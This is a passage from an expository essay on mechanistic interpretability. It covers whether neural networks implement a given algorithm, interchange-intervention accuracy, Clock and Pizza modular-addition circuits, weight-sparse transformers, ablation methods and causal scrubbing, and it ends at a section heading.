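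The weakest premise is that the best-fitting algorithm is the only one implemented. We can make any algorithm fit better by adding exceptions until it reproduces everything the network does. Suppose we give the original hand-built network an extra unit, which is 1 when all four inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and connect it to the output with a weight of 1. The network now wrongly answers "different" on (1, 1, 1, 1) and is right on the other 15 inputs. Interchanging B1 doesn't change the new unit, so with (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base the answer is always "different", which is wrong for the eight sources whose first pair is the same. The network therefore agrees with the original algorithm on 248 of 256 interchanges, or about 97%.

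An exact algorithm for this network would need an extra variable for "all four inputs are 1" and a clause that lets it override everything else. These additions improve the fit only by copying the network's fault. The shorter algorithm, which omits them, still explains almost everything about how the network compares pairs. Millière and Buckner warn about an extreme case of this problem, the Re-description Fallacy. A complete account of a language model as matrix multiplications would be accurate, but it would not explain how the model does any particular thing.

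### What makes a state an error

Geiger and colleagues have a further reason to take imperfect algorithms seriously. On many philosophical accounts, an internal state represents something only if it could misrepresent it. Suppose a network usually has one internal state for pairs that are the same and another for pairs that differ, but one differing pair produces the "same" state and the network gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network has misrepresented this pair. But an algorithm that matched the network exactly would define its variable to take the "same" value for this pair, so the state would count as correct. We can call it an error only if we give priority to an algorithm that fits the network less well.

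The task supplies a standard for the network's answers. The right answer for (1, 1, 1, 1) is "same", whatever algorithm the network implements. But the task doesn't label intermediate states, and on the view that Geiger and colleagues discuss, those states get their meaning largely from their causal role. So we can use the task to identify only some errors.

It does cover the altered network, whose first hidden layer registers both relations correctly on every 0/1 input. The error is only in the last step, which combines them wrongly. We can say that the network gets four inputs wrong on the same-or-different task without saying that it implements the same-or-different algorithm. It misrepresents no pair, so we don't need the original algorithm to explain its mistakes.

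Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible grounds for preferring an algorithm that fits less well. The algorithm may be simpler, and so more useful for prediction, or a larger system may treat the network's deviations from it as errors and tend to correct them. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar practice in linguistics, where Chomskyan linguists attribute many mistakes in speech to limits such as memory rather than to a gap in the speaker's knowledge of the language. They caution that this explanation needs independent evidence, since otherwise it could protect any theory from counterexamples. The same applies to networks. A high IIA alone gives us no reason to call the added unit a fault, but we would have some reason if further training removed the unit and left the comparison of pairs intact.

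The strict view is therefore right about what an unqualified "implements" should mean, but it is a poor guide to which algorithm to use as an explanation. The altered network implements the conditional rule. It is more useful to describe the network with the added unit as an approximation to the original algorithm and state its one fault.

### Thresholds

A compromise is to say that a network implements an algorithm if the mismatch stays below some tolerance. The α of Beckers and colleagues could serve as this tolerance. This gives a yes-or-no answer and allows for small faults, but the answer can depend on details of the test that have nothing to do with the network.

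Suppose the experimenter draws inputs so that each pair is the same with probability p, independently of the other pair. For the altered network and the original algorithm, an interchange of B1 fails when the source's first pair is the same and the base's second pair differs. So

IIA = 1 − p(1 − p)

| Chance that a pair is the same | IIA of the altered network | IIA of a network that always answers "same" |
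|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the altered network fails on the first set of inputs and passes on the second, although it is the same network in both tests. With p at 0.1, it would also count as implementing both the original algorithm and the conditional rule, even though the two disagree on 9% of the interchanges. With p at 0.01, a network that ignores its input would pass too.

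Discarding inputs that the network answers wrongly has a similar effect. If we keep only the 12 inputs that the altered network gets right, there are 144 pairs of base and source, and an interchange of B1 fails on 16 of them, so the IIA rises from 75% to 89%. A threshold is more useful if researchers choose the inputs and the tolerance before the test, based on how they plan to use the explanation, and report the score of a trivial network next to the result.

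### What can come in degrees

"How well does the algorithm match?" can refer to several quantities, and a network may do well on one and badly on another.

| Quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of interventions that agree | The altered network agrees with the original algorithm on 75% of interchanges |
| Range of inputs | The original hand-built network matches on 0/1 inputs but not on all real numbers |
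| Share of the behaviour explained | The three-step IOI algorithm gives the name that GPT-2 small usually prefers, but not how strongly the model prefers it |
| Fineness of description | An algorithm with B1 alone doesn't say whether the network compares the second pair as a separate step |
| Complexity of the map | A variable may correspond to a group of neurons, to a direction found by rotation, or only to a complicated nonlinear function of the layer |

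IIA measures only the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. Researchers can often raise it at the expense of something else in the table, by testing fewer kinds of input, dropping a variable that fits badly, or allowing a more flexible map. With a flexible enough map, even an untrained model can score highly. An algorithm with no intermediate variables leaves nothing inside the network to interchange, so it matches any network that gives the right answers. A 97% match to a detailed algorithm through a simple map may be much more informative than an exact match to an algorithm that coarse.

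The strict and graded views therefore conflict only over the first row of the table. Someone who insists on agreement under every intervention in scope can still accept that one exact algorithm is more detailed than another, or covers more inputs.

### Scattered and systematic failures

Even within that first row, a single number doesn't show where the failures occur. In the altered network, all 64 failures combine a source whose first pair is the same with a base whose second pair differs. The network agrees with the original algorithm on all 128 interchanges where the base's second pair is the same, but on only 64 of the 128 where it differs.

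Another network might also fail 64 times, but with 16 failures in each of the four combinations of B1 and B2. Its IIA would be 75% both overall and within each combination. No new rule for combining B1 and B2 could remove these failures, because the same values of B1 and B2 sometimes give one answer and sometimes the other. The experimenter would have to look for a missing variable or a better alignment. In the altered network, by contrast, the experimenter can work out the rule that fits from the pattern of failures.

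The way the experimenter groups the results can hide a pattern in the failures. In the network with the added unit, all eight failures occur when the two values in the source's first pair are equal and so are the two in the base's second pair. Agreement in that group is 56 out of 64, so the failures could look like noise. Grouping the results by base input shows that every failure has the base input (1, 1, 1, 1). If researchers publish only the overall IIA, readers can't check whether the failures are noise or come from a particular input.

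### Comparing two models without naming an algorithm

All these comparisons require someone to think of a candidate algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check whether two models work alike without saying how either works. Two models that solve the same task may not work alike, since networks can learn different algorithms for the same problem, as they do for modular addition. If a small model and a larger one do work alike, researchers could save effort by studying the small one and applying what they learn to the larger one.

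Their principle is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They take a model and alter components that play no part in the behaviour, which gives a variant that should still implement the same algorithm. Their test then has four steps:

1. Make variants of both models.
2. Check whether a variant of the first model is closer to another version of the same model than to a variant of the second. "Closer" means that a linear map converts one set of hidden activations into the other with less error.
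3. Do the same starting from the second model.
4. Repeat this n times, and count the number of checks, s, in which a model's own variant was at least as close.

The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models implement the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer in only about half of the checks. Each round has two checks, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is near 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

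Sun and Toneva first tried the test on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So congruity seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, and it can be very low even between models with nearly identical accuracy.

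Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, and between them it was 0.13. This agrees with the earlier findings, but the models that differ in circuit also differ in family. Models in a family tend to share an architecture and training data, and either could make their activations similar. The experiment with ten numbers is better evidence on this point, because the variants of each algorithm had different architectures and weights. Sun and Toneva also found unexpectedly high congruity between two of the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 models, and could only speculate about the reason.

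Researchers using this test don't have to work out what a circuit's components do, but they still have to find the circuit. Sun and Toneva needed to know which components they could safely alter to make variants for the IOI test, so they relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its performance on identifying parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, higher than the 0.43 between different sorting algorithms. It was significantly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which they had expected to depend mostly on syntax. Comparisons like this within one experiment are informative, but scores from different tasks don't seem to share a scale.

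Their theory explains part of the difficulty. They define the distance D between two algorithms as the furthest that any implementation of one is from the nearest implementation of the other. If R is the measured distance between the two models' activations, they prove, under some assumptions, that

(R − e) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + R + e + 2ω

Here e combines the difference between the models' outputs with the error in relating each layer linearly to the output. L limits how much a change in a circuit can change the activations, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the activations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each algorithm can differ.

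Very different activations therefore imply different algorithms, provided the error terms are small. Similar activations imply similar algorithms only if κ₁ and κ₂ are also small, so the algorithms must be detailed enough to leave little freedom in how a network implements them. For a coarse algorithm, the upper bound can be too loose to support a conclusion.

The two hand-built networks show how similar activations can mislead. The original and the altered version have identical hidden activations on every input, so comparing those activations can't distinguish them. On 0/1 inputs, their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, yet they give opposite answers on a quarter of those inputs.

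## Reading an algorithm off the weights

The two hand-built networks have the same hidden activations, but the difference between them is obvious from their output weights. Weights also cover more than activations do, because they determine what the network does on every input. In principle, someone could therefore confirm an algorithm from the weights alone, and researchers have nearly done this in a few small networks.

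### A hand-written replacement

InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a family of ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how earlier layers build these detectors. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines and early curves combine into the final curves. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect simpler shapes along its tangent. Apart from rotation, the ten detectors work almost identically, and so do many of the neurons that feed them. Shah estimates that this repetition reduces the amount to understand about fifty-fold.

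One member of the team then set about 50,000 weights by hand to make replacement neurons, without looking at the original weights. The replacements responded to synthetic curves much as the original neurons did across a range of radii and orientations. Unlike the original neurons, they were not robust to colours and textures.

This is strong evidence that the algorithm can detect curves and that the team understood it well enough to build it. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm, because different mechanisms can produce the same responses. The case that it does depends on the network's original weights. The trouble with colours and textures also shows that the description was incomplete.

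Many other neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things, which prevented the same approach from working elsewhere in the network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from many possible ones. It found curve detectors that studying single neurons had missed.

### Modular addition

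The Fourier method for modular addition comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It saw 30% of the possible pairs in training and eventually got almost all the others right. They claim that it uses this algorithm:

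1. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). This places each number at an angle on a circle.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Give each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

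4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the scores, and output the c with the highest total.

The algorithm doesn't need to compute a remainder, because adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by a whole number of full turns. In exact arithmetic one frequency would be enough, since the score reaches 1 only for the right answer. But the margin would be tiny. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers score about 2.6.

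The weights support the first and third steps directly. Nanda and colleagues took the matrix that encodes the input numbers and split it into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were more than negligible in size, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those. They then examined the matrix that converts the 512 MLP neurons into 113 logits. If the third step is right, this matrix should consist of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine in c for each of the five frequencies. An approximation built from these ten patterns differs from the actual matrix by less than 0.55% of its size. A network with an unrelated algorithm probably wouldn't end up with such a matrix.

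The second step is harder to read, because it passes through attention and the ReLU function. For this step, Nanda and colleagues relied mostly on activations. They looked at the combination of neurons that feeds the cosine pattern for k = 14 and found that it computes roughly

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

The two coefficients should be equal, and they nearly are. In each of the ten combinations, a single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation.

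A simple formula in one frequency describes 433 of the 512 neurons well. They also replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, and the loss (the error that training minimizes) rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, which suggests the rest is mostly noise.

### The Clock and the Pizza

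Two networks can have similar weights at both ends but compute different things in the middle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with standard attention and others with constant attention, where the weight a head gives each position doesn't depend on the input. Both kinds learned to place the numbers on circles, but only the network with standard attention used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other used an algorithm they call the Pizza.

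A clock face with 12 at the top shows how the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ. To compute 10 + 3, the Clock algorithm adds the angles 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3. For any two numbers that add up to 1 on a clock face, this midpoint lies on the line that runs through the centre from 15° to 195°. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions closest to each line look like opposite slices of a pizza.

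Adding angles requires the network to multiply values from a by values from b, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only an average and an absolute value, which ReLU units can compute easily. For one frequency, the two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, or 2 and 8. Those pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish them. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. The constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

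Zhong and colleagues use two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in a's representation and in b's. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two representations, so the effects are the same. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing a depends on b, and the two effects usually differ. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by that logit's spread over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza algorithm, because the extra factor depends on a − b.

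| Measurement | Standard attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

*The Clock and the Pizza* isolates single circles in the constant-attention network and compares its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variation, but the Clock formula still explains about 75%, so a researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have taken it for a decent approximation.

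These measurements all involve running the network as well as reading its weights, and a researcher needs some idea of the alternative algorithm to know what to measure. Some networks also don't clearly fit either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found some that run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel and others that don't place the numbers on circles.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these apparently different networks share one abstract algorithm. Both papers could be right, since two networks can match the same coarse algorithm but carry out its steps differently.

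### Two explanations of group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. A network can learn to take two shuffles as input and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) proposed that networks solve all such tasks with a generalized version of the Clock. Each shuffle corresponds to a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. In the simplest version, each matrix is a 5×5 grid of zeros and ones that records where each card goes, and the diagonal sum counts the cards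 that end up where they started. The sum reaches 5 only if c equals the combination of a and b, so the right answer gets the highest score. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is twice the Clock's cosine.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the networks sort shuffles into cosets, which are classes based on the group's subgroups. For example, all the shuffles that move card 1 to third place form one coset. If the first shuffle moves card 1 to third place and the second moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination moves card 1 to fifth place. A network that combines enough facts like this can identify the answer without multiplying whole matrices.

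It is hard to tell from the weights which explanation is right, because the two use much of the same mathematics. In the simplest matrix version, the entry for "card 1 goes to third place" is 1 for exactly the shuffles in the coset that puts card 1 third. Both explanations predict that a researcher will find these entries in the weights, but they differ on what the network does with them.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

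Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare explanations by using each one to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, so the comparison doesn't depend on how convincing the explanations look. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the proof as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound or lengthen the proof, but it can't make the bound false, because the bound has to hold for the actual weights.

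You can prove a network's accuracy without any explanation of how it works by running it on every possible input. An explanation is useful if it allows a shorter proof without weakening the bound on accuracy too much. The original hand-built network has 16 possible inputs, but its output depends only on a and b, here the distances within the two pairs.

| What the proof uses | Cases to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
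|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16 | 100% |
| The output depends only on a and b | 4 | 100% |
| The same, but checking only a = b = 0 | 1 | 25% |

The reduction in work can be much larger on bigger tasks. Gross and colleagues used one-layer transformers without MLPs that output the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. A proof that considered only the largest number, the last number and the worst possible choice for the rest would have 64³ cases, or about 262,000. But because it would assume the worst about the remaining numbers in every list, it might guarantee less than the true accuracy.

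Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs, and that the tightness of the resulting bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. But they couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what attention heads write, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.4, and each of 20 components has an unexplained part that could change that lead by 0.2 in either direction. If the signs were random, the errors would typically add up to about 0.9, and the right answer would still win. A worst-case proof has to allow for a total error of 4, so it can't guarantee that the right answer wins.

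In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu and colleagues applied this method to the dispute over shuffles. They found structure that both earlier explanations had missed and used it to explain the networks more fully. For shuffles of five objects, they turned their explanation into a proof that took about a third of the time needed to run every input. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

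This is a good reason to prefer the newer account, but the earlier ones may still be true and just too incomplete to support a proof. The result also leaves open how the other 55% of networks work. They may work differently, or worst-case assumptions may have weakened the proof too much.

### Checking every step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard weaker than a proof but stricter than a comparison of final answers. It divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps. One function translates activations into the algorithm's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Each of the paper's four main axioms requires agreement on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the allowed error rate.

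| | Compare the value after the step | Compare the network's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use the algorithm for one step | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| Use the algorithm for every step so far | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The second row is necessary because errors can build up. If each step agrees on 95% of inputs, four steps in a row are guaranteed to agree on at least 80%, but with 20 steps there is no guarantee of any agreement. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues tested the parts of the modular addition algorithm one at a time and didn't present evidence of the second kind.

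Palumbo and colleagues' own example is a small transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The input is a list of ten clauses, such as "x0 or x1" and "x1 or not x2", with up to five variables. The network decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. They conclude that its first block organizes the formula into clauses and its second tries out possible assignments, which is feasible for a small network because there are only 32. They worked out the first block from attention patterns, but these weren't enough for the second, so they fitted decision trees to it. They report that the algorithms for this network and the modular addition one both satisfy their axioms.

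The axioms are easy to test because the researcher only has to count violations on a sample. If 10,000 inputs produce no violations, the error rate is below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution, whereas a proof over all inputs covers every case. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The researcher also still has to choose the translation functions.

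### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train a network so that its weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron in a network trained this way has only a few connections.

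The researchers tested the sparse models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same overall loss.

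The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark, one for its presence and one for its type. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections in total, including these nine, so Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to understand the circuit without data from the task.

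Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far. This suggests that the model could wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket, because two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than one among ten. Gao and colleagues found that the full model made mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is impressive evidence because the explanation predicted errors on inputs outside the original task. But the circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without task data.

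Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with maps between their activations, but describe the results as preliminary. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to get sparse weights from an already trained dense model.

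A small circuit may also misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, largely reproduced the finding about circuit size on simple English tasks, then put the circuits through stricter tests. In one test, the circuit had to output "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsensical task with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.

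Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about two people of different genders. A circuit could predict the right pronoun in these by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences in which both people had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the circuits relied on that rule and got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

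These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. Drori also set unused nodes to zero. Using averages instead, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. But the average-based circuits had around 100 nodes even for matching a name to a pronoun, so some of the apparent simplicity may come from how researchers extract the circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask when each weight matters, without first choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule that describes those places. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If the rule is right, this should undo most of the change in the predictions, and restoring the weight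 everywhere else should undo little. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

On fresh text, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled in two sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights lack a reliable description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The researchers found them by disabling weights and running the model on text, so the method doesn't literally read an algorithm off the weights.

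### What stops direct reading in large models

Large models are hard to read partly because they appear to represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features have to overlap, so a weight between two neurons takes part in many unrelated computations. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do. This is some reason for optimism, but a compact circuit for one behaviour doesn't give each weight a single meaning across all inputs.

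Even perfect features wouldn't solve the problem. Features connect through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are pairs of features to connect, so a useful connection between one pair creates accidental connections between others. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures these accidental connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The network has about 331 million virtual weights, which are direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Each is a product of the network's actual weights.

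After the token "IN", the largest virtual weight to an output raises the score of "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the network outweigh it. But someone who read the largest weights first would conclude that the network had learned to complete "IN" with "utions".

The size of a weight is sometimes informative. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, as you would expect. But you can't tell from the weights alone whether their size is misleading. To find out, the researchers had to estimate each weight's effect on the predictions over about 537 million tokens of text. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect then raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The remaining 15% still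 amounts to about 50 million connections, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original network.

This network was also unusually easy to analyse because it had only one layer and no normalization, an input-dependent rescaling step used in most transformers. Without that step, each direct path through the network is a fixed product of matrices. In an ordinary large model, the strength of a path varies from one text to the next, so no single number describes it. The number of possible connections also grows quickly with the number of features, reaching a trillion between two layers with a million features each.

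## Testing a claim by changing the network's activations

Researchers can rarely identify an algorithm directly from a large model's weights, so most of the evidence for published circuits comes from interventions. What they can conclude from an intervention depends on which activations they replace and what they replace them with.

### Three ways to remove a component

An ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activations. Zero ablation sets them to 0. Mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs. Resampling ablation sets them to their values on another input chosen at random, so it is an interchange intervention with a random source.

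The choice can matter a great deal, even in the original hand-built network for the same-or-different task. Suppose each input value is 0 or 1, and the two values in the first pair match in 90% of inputs, regardless of the second pair. We then ablate the first two hidden units, which sum to a, the distance between the values in the first pair.

| Ablation | Value of a | The network answers as if | Correct answers |
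|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 1 | – | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | the first pair were the same | 90% |
| Mean | 0.1 | the first pair differed | 10% |
| Resampling | 0 in 90% of runs, 1 in 10% | the first pair came from another input | 82% |

This network represents "same" as a = 0, so zero isn't a neutral value here. The mean, 0.1, isn't neutral either, because no input in the set produces it and the network responds to it as it would to 1. Someone who tried only zero ablation might conclude that these units hardly matter, even though the network gets almost everything wrong under mean ablation.

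*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues for resampling. People who say that a component doesn't matter usually mean that its activations carry no information the behaviour depends on. They rarely mean that the activations could take any value, since huge values would break almost any network. Resampling tests this claim fairly directly, because the new activations are typical of the component but don't depend on the current input.

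### Necessary components and sufficient circuits

If ablating a component lowers performance, the network needs that component, at least while everything else stays as it is. If ablating everything outside a circuit preserves performance, the circuit is sufficient.

Showing that a component is sufficient for a behavior doesn't show that it is necessary, or vice versa. If two components can each do a job alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. The reverse is true if the job requires both. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads make the name movers unnecessary, but that doesn't mean the name movers do nothing in the intact model.

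A component can also be necessary for uninteresting reasons, such as supplying a constant that later layers rely on. And a circuit can pass a test of sufficiency because it includes far too much of the network, since the whole network always passes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues combined these ideas into three criteria for the IOI circuit. Let F be the average difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's. Let M be the full model and C be the circuit, run with the heads outside it mean-ablated.

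- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- **Minimality:** for every component v of the circuit, there is some subset K such that removing v as well as K changes F substantially.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness and reported that the circuit kept about 87% of the full model's lead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later used resampling to compare answers instead of leads, and found that the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99.00% of new prompts. The figures are compatible because a circuit can give the right name with a smaller lead than the full model's.

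The completeness test is meant to catch missing backups. A circuit that included the name movers but not the backup heads might well be faithful. But if we disabled the name movers in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit would fail while the model would perform almost as well as before. The 26-head circuit does include backups, but it still failed the hardest version of this test, which searched for the subset K that made the circuit and the model differ most, so something outside the 26 heads must contribute.

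The subset K in the definition of minimality also allows for backup heads. Removing one from the intact circuit changes little, and it matters only once the name movers are removed. The criterion is fairly lenient because the researcher can choose a different K for each component. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests of similar criteria to six circuits from the literature. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

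A circuit can do well on one criterion and badly on another. The Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation, passed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, but it gave the full model's answer only 34% of the time under Geng and colleagues' resampling.

All three criteria test which components belong in the circuit, not what each component does. If Wang and colleagues had listed the same 26 heads but described the S-inhibition heads wrongly, these scores would have been the same.

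### Causal scrubbing step by step

Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test the description as well as the list. A hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph of the network, whose nodes are computations and whose arrows show which results each computation uses
- a second graph for the interpretation, usually much smaller
- a correspondence that matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the network.

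The hypothesis implies that any node or arrow of the network without a match is unimportant. If the hypothesis is right, we should be able to make two kinds of replacement without reducing performance. We can replace a matched node's activation with its activation on any other input for which the interpretation gives that node the same value, and we can replace anything unmatched with its value on any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can in the same run.

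Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers and answers true or false. Components A, B and C feed into D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of these is true. C and the third number don't matter. One run could go like this:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true".
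2. Draw an input that gives D the same value, such as (8, 0, 4). A's check succeeds on this input and B's fails, but D is still true.
3. For A, draw an input on which A's check also succeeds, such as (4, 1, 2). Feed A the 4 from this input. Take the other two numbers from a random input, because A should ignore them.
4. For B, draw an input on which B's check also fails, such as (9, 2, 5). Feed B the 2, again with random numbers in the other places.
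5. For C, use its activation on a random input.
6. Compute D from these activations, let the network finish, and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The network's final answer now depends on half a dozen unrelated inputs that share with the reference input only the features that are relevant under the hypothesis. The experimenter repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the average loss with the ordinary loss.

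### Scores on two small transformers

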